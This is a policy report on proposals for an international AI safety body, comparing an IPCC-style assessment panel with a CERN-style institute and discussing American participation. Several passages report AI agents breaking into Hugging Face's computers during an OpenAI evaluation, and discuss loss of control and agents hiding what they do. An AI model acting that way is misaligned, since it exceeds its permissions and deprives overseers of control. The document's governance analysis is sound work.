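# An international research body to advise governments on AI safety, and the problem of American participation

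## What would an international research body on AI safety do?

An international research body on AI safety would bring together scientists from many countries to study the dangers of the most advanced AI, advise governments about them and publish the results. Academics, technology executives and heads of government have proposed versions of it since 2018, usually modelled on the United Nations' climate panel or the European physics laboratory CERN. The closest existing body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The US government has opposed the panel. American opposition is a bigger problem here than it would be in most fields of science, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

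### What governments want to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, help with chemistry and hold a conversation, whereas older AI typically did a single job. The frontier moves quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Frontier development is concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors, according to a five-yearly expert survey summarised in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

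The dangers fall roughly into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses a model to cause harm. Ho and colleagues' examples were dangerous chemicals and software that attacks critical infrastructure, and The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* listed misinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats. An accident happens when a system does not act as its makers intended, and accidents do more harm as people rely on AI for more important work.

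The extreme case is loss of control. The UN Panel, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or switch it off. The paper discusses an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep more capable agents under control, though it did not predict that severe loss of control would follow.

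Officials can seldom check any of this for themselves. The main reasons, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), are that nobody systematically collects or publishes data on what current systems can do, and that companies hold much of the important data and guard it from competitors. Researchers also publish much of the best work without peer review because the field moves too fast to wait for it, so officials can't rely on peer review as the usual quick test of whether a scientific claim deserves trust.

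The experts also disagree, so a minister who consults several of them may get conflicting advice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter in which about 400 scientists called for international oversight of advanced AI. LeCun did not sign it. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he thinks the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures.

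The UN Panel warned that governments that wait for clear proof may get it too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued for an impartial source of advice because politicians and the public need to know "what they are regulating, and why".

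Several governments have hired their own scientists to do this work. The argument for doing it jointly is that people use AI models across borders and the damage also crosses borders, so national rules may fail to protect even the country that makes them. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, made this argument in 2023, and governments have since said much the same. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Governments agree less about which risks come first. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said that governments in the developing world see the dangers quite differently from the few countries that lead the technology. Pouget and colleagues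 expected many poorer countries to worry more about missing the benefits.

### Four tasks

First, such a body could summarise research. Its experts would read published work, judge how strong the evidence is, and report what is known and what is disputed. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its 2024 interim version drew mostly on academic work about what advanced systems can do, how well people can test them or make them safer, and what harm they might cause. This method is limited by the scope and quality of published research, and Pouget and colleagues pointed out that secret or proprietary data could not be used in that report.

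A body could also do its own research, including experiments on why models behave dangerously, ways of training them to behave better and procedures for deploying them safely. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds benchmarks for measuring a model's robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias, all of which profit-seeking companies may undersupply. Anyone could use these once they existed, which is the usual reason for public funding.

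Testing models is closely related to research but narrower. A tester examines a particular model, preferably before its release, to find out what it can do and how people might misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, does this. The results can go out of date when the next model appears, so testing has to be continual, and it depends on companies providing their models. An international tester could compare models from rival companies, which no company is well placed to do.

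The body would also advise governments and spread the findings. A good experiment is of little use to a minister who never hears of it or can't understand it. The UN Panel's paper on the Hugging Face incident is a good example of this work. In it, the Panel explained what had happened, separated that from what might happen later, and reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity handle comparable dangers, for example by reporting incidents.

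In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Ho and colleagues borrow the usual formula from the climate panel: advice should be "policy-relevant" but never "policy-prescriptive". For example, an adviser could tell governments that a safeguard fails in a third of tests and leave them to decide whether to ban the product.

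### Advising is different from regulating

A research body can't make rules that companies or states have to follow, as a regulator does, or check whether they follow them, as an inspector does. If a company ignores the body's findings, nothing happens to the company unless a government acts.

Ho and colleagues made a similar distinction between two groups of international functions. The first includes safety research and building consensus about risks, along with developing AI and widening access to it. The second includes setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. Inspections of large data centres, modelled on nuclear inspections, would belong in the second group.

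Testing can be either research or enforcement, depending on the consequence of failing. The same test can inform the public about a model or determine whether its maker gets a licence to sell it. Ho and colleagues accordingly class the evaluation of dangerous characteristics as research, and audits and evaluations that check compliance as enforcement.

Many recent proposals fall on the regulating side, or close to it. The 400 scientists asked for a body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Of these two functions, only the registry might count as research. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, went further in November 2026, arguing that agreement to a set of safety principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.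 The UN separates research from regulation. Its Panel supplies evidence, and governments discuss how to regulate at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose opening Global Issues covered in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for AI developers, so the United States may be more willing to join a body that only studies and advises. An advisory role does not guarantee American participation, though, since the United States opposed the UN Panel, which is also an advisory body.

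### Two designs

Most proposals follow one of two models. The first is an assessment panel, a group of experts who review existing research for governments but do no experiments of their own. It is based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Ho and colleagues sketched an AI version called the Commission on Frontier AI. A panel needs no laboratory and can draw members from countries that have no AI industry. Eline Chivot objected to the analogy in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, written when France was promoting such a panel in 2018. She argued that climate science has an objective truth to assess, whereas AI raises ethical questions and trade-offs that no panel can resolve. She is right about the trade-offs, but governments most lack help with factual questions, such as whether a given model can help an amateur make a pathogen or whether agents hide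 what they are doing. A more serious weakness is that a panel cannot assess unpublished evidence.

A joint research institute would produce evidence itself, with staff, computers and experiments paid for by several states, as European governments have paid for CERN since 1954. Ho and colleagues called their version an AI Safety Project. Chatham House expects that such an institute would need data centres, scarce specialised chips and privileged access to the leading companies' models and training data. That access would be hard to secure, because an institute devoted to safety would probably not own the most capable models and would depend on the companies for information about them. Researchers might also prefer to work where the models are. Ho and colleagues named access to models as a key challenge, along with the risk of drawing safety researchers away from the companies that most need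 them. Chatham House also warns that such an institute could not replace regulation.

The two designs divide the four tasks. A panel summarises and advises, while an institute does research and can test models. Either would have to publish its findings to be of much use to governments that don't take part.

### What American buy-in means

People often speak of the United States being "in" or "out" of an international body. In practice American buy-in can take four forms:

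- The government joins, which gives it a seat and a say.
- It pays part of the cost.
- It permits American companies and scientists to take part, for instance by sharing models or serving as experts.
- It acts on the findings, whether or not it helped to produce them.

A government can give one of these and withhold another. On 9 November 2026 Macron announced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration in favour of independent evaluation of frontier models and sharing information about serious incidents. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States was not among the first six states to sign, which were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

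A research body may need American permission to test models even where nobody has asked the United States to join or pay. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute belongs to the British state, but its early access to those models then depended on a decision in Washington. The administration reversed itself in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, was confident that testing would go ahead, but when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome"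 (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Timeline

- **March 2018:** Macron proposes an international panel on AI.
- **December 2018:** Canada and France announce plans for a panel on the model of the IPCC. Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, sets out the case for an "IPCC for AI".
- **January 2020:** Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reports that the planned panel has become the Global Partnership on AI and that the United States dislikes the plan.
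- **October 2023:** Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, revive the idea for frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a co-author.
- **November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit Britain commissions what becomes the International AI Safety Report, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union.
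- **May 2024:** Bengio's team presents the interim report in Seoul.
- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI.
- **November 2024:** An international network of national AI safety institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly establishes the UN Panel, by a resolution that the United Nations numbers 79/325.
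- **3 March 2026:** The Panel's 40 members, whose appointments date from February, hold their first meeting.
- **July 2026:** The Panel releases its preliminary report, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva days later.
- **21 September 2026:** The Panel releases its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident.
- **9 November 2026:** The Élysée publishes the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
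- **23 November 2026:** At a summit in Barbados the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls for a multilateral framework on AI risk. He wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
- **End of December 2026:** Guterres is due to leave office, as allAfrica noted in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

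## How would a panel that assesses existing research work?

The IPCC, the usual model for an AI assessment panel, involves governments in nearly every stage of a report. This slows the work, but it is also a major reason governments accept the results.

### The climate panel's procedure

Governments first settle the scope. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, experts meet to draft an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to proceed and, if so, agree on the contents, schedule and budget. A government that helped choose the report's questions can't easily complain later that it covers the wrong ones. But the IPCC has 195 members and works by consensus, so a few governments can delay agreement.

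The IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023, but governments still haven't agreed when to publish its three main reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them by 2028, when governments will review their progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden on reviewers and let more countries take part, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). A session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth failed attempt since 2024 to agree on a timetable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). It ran past its closing date, which was hard on small delegations that needed to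 get home. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, so work on the assessment can continue, but they put off the timetable again.

It is hard to tell how much of the case for delay is sincere. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argued that a very quick process would not be inclusive. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that some scientists in poorer countries do struggle to publish in time, or to get leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states instead blamed "entrenched interests", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). After an earlier session, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) observed that governments in both camps had appealed to inclusion. A government that wanted to stall an AI assessment could make the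 same appeal, which would be just as hard to refute.

Once governments have agreed on the outline of an IPCC report, they nominate experts to write it, as do observer organisations and the Bureau, the group of elected scientists who run the work. The Bureau then chooses among the nominees, considering expertise, gender, region and the mix of experienced authors and newcomers. Experts who are not chosen may register as reviewers. Governments are more likely to trust a report that their own scientists helped to write, but recruiting the authors takes time. According to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*, governments approved the outline of a special report on cities about seven months before its lead authors were due to meet for the first time, in March 2025.

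The authors then write a first draft. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. Experts from anywhere can apply to comment on the draft. The authors then revise the chapters, draft a summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments for comment. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who make sure that the authors take account of every comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes all the comments and replies. Governments can comment on the summary once more before they meet to approve it. By then they have long known about any unwelcome findings, and anyone who objected can see the authors' reply.

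To leave time for all this reviewing, each report has a cut-off date for new research. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, explained in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029* that later assessments can consider research that misses it. That may mean a wait of several years.

In the last step, governments go through the summary line by line with the authors until they agree on every sentence. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without debating the wording. An IPCC author writing in ECO Magazine called the approval session gruelling. Governments have five days to approve a summary of about 40 pages, plus a reserve day that they often use.

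The authors attend the approval of the summary so that no change contradicts the underlying report, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). This protects the summary from false statements better than from omissions. During approval of the most recent synthesis report, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

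In exchange, the findings become hard for governments to disown. Once approved, they count as a factual basis that all governments recognise, according to AWP's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of this final stage, traces sentences from the summary into ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. IPCC findings also contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius.

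Approval, the most notorious part of the procedure, takes only about a week, and the earlier stages take most of the time. A full assessment takes five to seven years. The cities report will have taken about two and a half years from its outline if governments consider it in March 2027, as planned. An AI panel that dropped only line-by-line approval would save little time and would lose the stage at which governments commit themselves to the findings.

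### What the AI proposals change

Four proposals adapt this model to AI. In 2023, Suleyman and colleagues proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, and Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed giving the task to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

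| Design | Who controls the text | How often it reports | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists write it and governments approve the summary | Every five to seven years | Climate change |
| International Panel on AI Safety | Experts | Regularly | AI safety and security |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Experts, possibly with government approval | No set interval | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI |
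| Two-report plan: UN report | Scientists and governments together | Every few years | Risks and benefits of AI in general |
| Two-report plan: independent report | Academics | At least once a year | Risks of advanced AI |
| NeurIPS process | Researchers at the conference | Once a year, with work in between | Technical questions that matter for policy |

The International Panel on AI Safety would limit governments' involvement. Suleyman and colleagues set out seven design principles for it, none of which requires governments to approve its findings. They say the panel should draw experts from all over the world, let scientists lead, concentrate on safety and security, protect companies' intellectual property, stay out of politics, develop recognised benchmarks and have stable funding that leaves it free to reach its own conclusions.

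The panel would also take on work that the IPCC leaves to others, by estimating when AI might reach particular milestones and helping to create measurements where no agreed ones existed. The proposal left funding, governance, international buy-in and protection from politics for further discussion, which are most of the hard questions about such a body. It also asked for freedom from commercial bias. That would take some care, since the panel would depend on companies for much of its information and several of the proposal's authors had run technology companies.

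Ho and colleagues also wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the politicians, though they allowed that a commission that prioritized legitimacy might copy line-by-line approval. They worried most that there was too little science to assess. They pointed out that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment and drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison. An established discipline also gives scientists some protection against pressure from the governments that nominate them, and AI safety had no such discipline.

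They suggested that the commission could encourage the missing research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also write a common framework of concepts, as the international panel on biodiversity (IPBES) has done. But they doubted that a commission with broad political membership could build a scientific consensus, and thought that less formal advisory panels might be better suited to how fast AI changes.

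AI researchers now write plenty of papers, and NeurIPS alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet Bommasani complains that basic facts remain unclear, such as what people use AI models for. He argues that the International AI Safety Report already gathers evidence well, but that nobody has the task of getting scientists to agree on what the evidence means.

His plan has three trial parts. A standing group of researchers would work on disputed questions through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. The conference would also invite papers that compare conflicting results or survey what scientists think, and hold public debates with polls before and after. He would begin with technical matters, such as which tests of a model's abilities are valid and whether the amount of computing power used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers have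 already written thresholds for computing power into rules, although researchers disagree about whether they work.

Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business, and he replies that the conference already takes papers on AI policy. He expects others to say that the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on how to measure them. That answer is persuasive for questions about testing, but less so for getting governments to accept the findings. Bommasani thinks that a process good enough to convince scientists would probably convince policymakers as well, but the IPCC has never relied on that, and involves governments in the work so that they will stand by the result. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, a conflict of interest that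 he believes it can manage.

Consensus has a further drawback, which he acknowledges. Critics of the IPCC have argued that seeking agreement leads it to emphasise likely, quantified outcomes and play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a panel that reported only what everyone accepted would say least about the dangers that led people to propose it. The IPCC partly addresses this by using a fixed vocabulary to state how confident its authors are in each finding, and sometimes by describing rival interpretations. An AI panel would need to do this far more often.

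### Inclusion, speed and rigour

Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. To win the support of most countries, a panel has to cover the subjects they care about, including the economic benefits of AI, which gives its members more to argue over. A panel that covers only the most advanced systems can move faster, but many governments may ignore it. A panel that accepts only peer-reviewed research misses much of the latest evidence. A small group of independent scientists could review that evidence quickly, but governments would feel little obligation to accept its findings.

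They propose dividing the work. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, much as they are at the IPCC. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would have editorial control of this report, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. The academics could also describe possible futures, which government drafters would probably quarrel over. The UN could formally request the academics' report as evidence for its own, without having to wait for it or agree with it.

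The authors found no ideal host for the annual report. The national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge and contacts in the companies, but came from a small group of mostly rich countries. The OECD, an organisation of 38 generally wealthy countries, had long experience of producing yearly expert reports but would find it hard to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, had wider reach but less dependable funding. If governments could manage only one report, the authors thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most practical choice.

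Some ways of involving governments fall between these two. The UN's committee on atomic radiation lets governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they don't approve the text. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They also suggested that IPBES summaries receive less government scrutiny than IPCC ones. The difference may be small, since IPBES's production guide also requires its plenary to approve each summary line by line.

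Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it, and with two reports, a government that disliked one could quote the other. Still, the division seems sensible, because one report would be meant to produce findings quickly and the other to get governments to accept them as their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international cooperation and also identified a UN panel and a continued International AI Safety Report as promising.

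### Keeping up with new models

The IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. A panel that had begun a full IPCC cycle when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would publish its assessment between late 2027 and late 2029. Even at the pace of the cities report, it would have taken until the middle of 2025. In 2026 the leading companies have been releasing new models every few months, so any account of what current systems can do would be out of date before governments had finished commenting on the first draft.

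Some findings may remain relevant through several generations of models, such as whether a type of test can detect dangerous behaviour or whether a safeguard tends to fail under pressure. A slow report could reasonably cover these and leave the abilities of particular models to a quicker process.

An annual report helps, but several important models may be released between editions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 22 experts discussed a related problem, how to maintain formal estimates of the risks from AI. They did not agree on how often to update these estimates, but generally agreed that a fixed schedule was not enough and that updates should follow significant events, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a test result that overturns an earlier assumption. A panel could likewise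 publish short papers after such events, between its main reports. The UN Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in within months of the incident, which suggests that this is feasible.

Governments could not approve such papers line by line, because nearly 200 delegations will not meet for a week every time a company releases a model. A short update's credibility would therefore depend only on its authors' reputations. Governments could endorse the main points later, in the slower report, if they still mattered.

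### What companies don't publish

Working faster would not help a panel if outsiders can't check the evidence. AI companies keep some of it to themselves, such as the results of their own tests, how customers use their models and the harm they have already seen. The IPCC can use industry reports, but its authors have to judge their quality, and its system of open comments and replies assumes that other experts can check the sources.

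Suleyman and colleagues hoped that a panel with a record of protecting trade secrets would win companies' confidence, so that they would share information "at a high level of detail". This would probably mean confidential briefings. The panel would learn more, but its readers would have to take its conclusions on trust, and a company could describe its successes and leave out the rest. Pouget and colleagues recognised that competition and legal worries would affect what companies shared.

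They proposed trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national safety institutes, to stand between the companies and the scientists. An intermediary would collect the data, remove or combine the sensitive parts and publish what was left. It could collect the same information in the same form from several companies, which would make selective disclosure easier to spot than in a private briefing. A participant in their workshop thought the industry had real interest in taking part.

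Some information would remain too dangerous to publish in any form. The experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured several levels of disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed attack scenarios only for trusted technical bodies. This would be awkward for an international panel because its members come from rival states, and a government may not want a foreign scientist to read a detailed account of how a model could help an attacker.

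All these arrangements depend on companies choosing to cooperate. Pouget and colleagues mention two ways to encourage cooperation: laws that require companies to report certain facts, and legal protection for companies that report honestly. A panel could provide neither, so it would need help from governments with legal power over the companies, above all the US government.

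## How would an institute that does its own research work?

A joint research institute would need a site, staff, computers and a steady budget, and the countries paying for it would have to agree on who controls them. CERN is the usual model because its founders settled most of these questions in a single treaty.

### How CERN is built

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" on high-energy particles, and to closely related work. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them available. These rules probably made it easier for governments to share a laboratory, since no member could use it to develop weapons or keep the laboratory's discoveries to itself. Members also promise to exchange scientific information,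 but they may withhold it for reasons of national security.

Each CERN member pays according to its national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures. The governing council revises the scale every three years. It can cap a country's share of a programme or lower the bill for a poorer member.

Large economies pay more, but every country has one vote on the council. Each country sends at most two delegates. According to Chatham House, one speaks for the government and the other for the country's scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. The council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

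Some of CERN's strength comes from habits that the treaty doesn't require. The law professor Kevin Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), notes that the council usually reaches consensus even where it could vote. Members also accept that their own industries may not receive contracts in return for their contributions. Some pay from their foreign policy budgets, which are less likely to suffer large cuts.

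CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born* lists twelve founding states: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Frazier twice counts eleven. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025, according to CERN's *Member states*.

The convention required CERN to cooperate with its members' own physics laboratories and avoid duplicating their work, but it did not require members to close them. Several founding members kept their national machines running for years, then shut them and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier considers this move pivotal because it made CERN the place where ambitious particle physicists had to work.

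National AI bodies are still growing. In October 2026 Britain announced about $160 million in extra funding for its AI Security Institute (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). A new international institute would have to compete with such bodies for staff, at least at first.

### Frazier's case for research before regulation

Frazier thinks governments have been too quick to regulate AI and too slow to study it. He proposes a "research-regulation cycle" in which researchers first investigate the risks of a technology and turn their findings into recommendations. Governments then write rules based on those recommendations and pay for research into the remaining questions, which starts the cycle again.

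Frazier's example is car safety. For decades people learned about the dangers of cars mostly from accidents, and accident reports often left out why a crash had happened or whether anyone could have prevented it. American insurers eventually saw that safer cars would mean fewer claims, so they paid engineers to run crash tests. The tests exposed weak designs, regulators raised their standards, and the next cars faced harder tests. He wants safety research to start earlier for AI than it did for cars.

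Frazier wants the institute to do what he calls "risk research". This would be open-ended enough to find unexpected dangers, but would concentrate on the harm AI might do to society, politics, the economy and the environment. Companies have little reason to pay for it because they can't sell the results, so it needs public money. It also needs expertise and independence, and Frazier argues that American states and individual countries have too little of each.

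He compares the billions that Meta planned to spend on computing with the $140 million that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, was to divide among six AI projects. The planners of the National AI Research Resource, a proposed American facility for researchers, asked for $2.6 billion at the start and a little under $1 billion a year afterwards to serve about 19,000 users. He doubts that Congress would pay that much, and recalls that the House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a $5 billion American particle accelerator. He concludes that even the richest country may not sustain expensive science by itself.

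On expertise, he argues that talented AI researchers live in many countries and that companies outbid public employers for them. An AI project also needs several kinds of specialist, and a small labour market may not have them all. An international body could recruit everywhere.

Independence is harder for a national laboratory because its government usually wants it to help the country compete. The planners of the American facility wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI. Frazier expects that Congress would hold researchers to that aim even if that meant neglecting risks, and that foreign scientists would hesitate to join. A computing service proposed in California would have accepted private donations, and he worried that donors would steer its research.

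The point about independence is the strongest of the three. The point about money now looks too pessimistic, at least for testing. Britain alone pays for its institute, which is, according to Reid, the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models.

Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely, although these arguments seem to support one. CERN began soon after the Second World War, when governments were unusually willing to build international institutions. Its founders were near neighbours with similar aims, and they agreed on what the laboratory was for. Governments might not agree on whether an AI institute should only test models that companies submit or also develop ways to make them safer, and each added task could deter another government from joining.

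Governments would also hold back their best resources, because they see AI as a source of military and economic power. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Even close allies find it hard to work together. Frazier notes that American law kept Japanese citizens out of sensitive US-funded research.

He may exaggerate how much CERN's founders had in common. Yugoslavia was a communist state, and West Germany joined alongside several countries that Germany had occupied less than ten years earlier. This suggests that governments can share a laboratory without much trust in each other, provided that the research threatens none of them, which is a much harder condition to meet in AI.

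Frazier considers an IPCC for AI more feasible because an assessment panel costs less, suits a field whose researchers already work all over the world, and gives governments a stake in the findings. IPCC authors work unpaid, but he doubts that AI experts, who have plenty of lucrative offers, would volunteer for reports that had to come out much more often than the IPCC's. The body would therefore have to spend money on recruiting and keeping them, and on equipment for checking the latest research. It might also support regional research centres in places with few AI specialists.

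This argument has a gap. Frazier's main reason for an international body is that nobody else can afford enough chips, data and experts to study AI properly, and a panel that reviews papers would not supply them. If governments refuse to pool their resources, a panel may be the best they can manage, but the shortage of risk research would remain.

He partly avoids the problem by saying that the choice between the two models matters less, for now, than paying for the research at all. His final recommendations apply to either:

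- The founders should write independence into the body's charter, for example by forbidding commercial research.
- Members should commit themselves to regular contributions, with enough supporters to keep the money secure.
- The body should recruit from the whole world, and governments should treat their national programmes as "back-up plans".

Meta helped to fund the series in which Lawfare published the paper. Lawfare says the funders had no say over its content, but companies that face regulation stand to gain if governments put research before rules. The car example shows that governments made better rules once they had crash tests, not that they should have waited for the tests before making any rules.

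### Two early designs

*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), a paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute. A US government commission on AI and national security had recommended one the year before. The institute would be on an American campus and have its own laboratory. The National Science Foundation would be its main sponsor, but allied governments would share the cost and control. They would also negotiate a founding agreement covering its values, research agenda and security rules.

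Only "like-minded" countries could join, and one stated purpose was to reinforce American leadership in AI. The research would range from basic science to practical applications and governance. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described the plan as still exploratory.

Ho and colleagues' own AI Safety Project has a narrower subject. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models to work on technical ways of reducing the risks. Ho and colleagues left open who would belong and where the laboratory would be.

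The Stanford plan gives Washington an obvious reason to pay, but countries outside the group might distrust research from an institute meant to strengthen the United States. The AI Safety Project could in principle include rivals, because its results would be useful to everyone, but no country has a particular reason to provide the chips.

Ho and colleagues were themselves unsure that safety research needed an international laboratory. In a table matching international tasks to goals, they marked building consensus as a "yes" for the goal of making AI safe, but safety research as only a "maybe". They thought joint research would be worthwhile if it made faster progress or spread the results further than existing efforts did.

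### Plans with a budget

Since then, "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for quite different projects. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts behind the name and found no consistent view of what such a body should do. The plans and projects with published budgets also vary greatly in size.

| Plan | Countries | Stated funding | Main purpose |
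|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, 2025 | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Trustworthy AI, eventually at the frontier |
| EU computing centres, 2025 | EU members | €20 billion | Computing for companies and researchers |
| European Future AI Initiative, 2026 | Seven EU members | Over €1 billion for the first phase | Long-term AI research |
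| LawZero, 2026 | Canada and Germany, as funders | Up to 300 million Canadian dollars | A safer kind of AI |

The largest plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, set out the budget in 2024, and the centre's *Building CERN for AI* followed with a detailed blueprint. About €25 billion would go on data centres. Some programmes would fund teams at universities and companies around Europe, and others would bring their staff together at a central site.

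Under the blueprint, the institute would differ from CERN in several ways. Political representatives would fill the governing board, on the reasoning that governments would try to influence such an important institution anyway and had better do it openly. Countries could join as full or partial members, and only full members would vote or see the most sensitive research. The institute would also sell licences to some of its models.

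The blueprint rejects a treaty like CERN's because it would take too long. In February 1952, CERN's founders agreed to plan a laboratory, and the convention came into force in September 1954. The blueprint instead recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. The EU's supercomputing partnership took this form and was running ten months after it was proposed.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the comparison with CERN. In February 2025 she announced four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips between them, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. But any company could use these centres, and they would have no shared research programme like CERN's. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s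 ‘CERN for AI’*).

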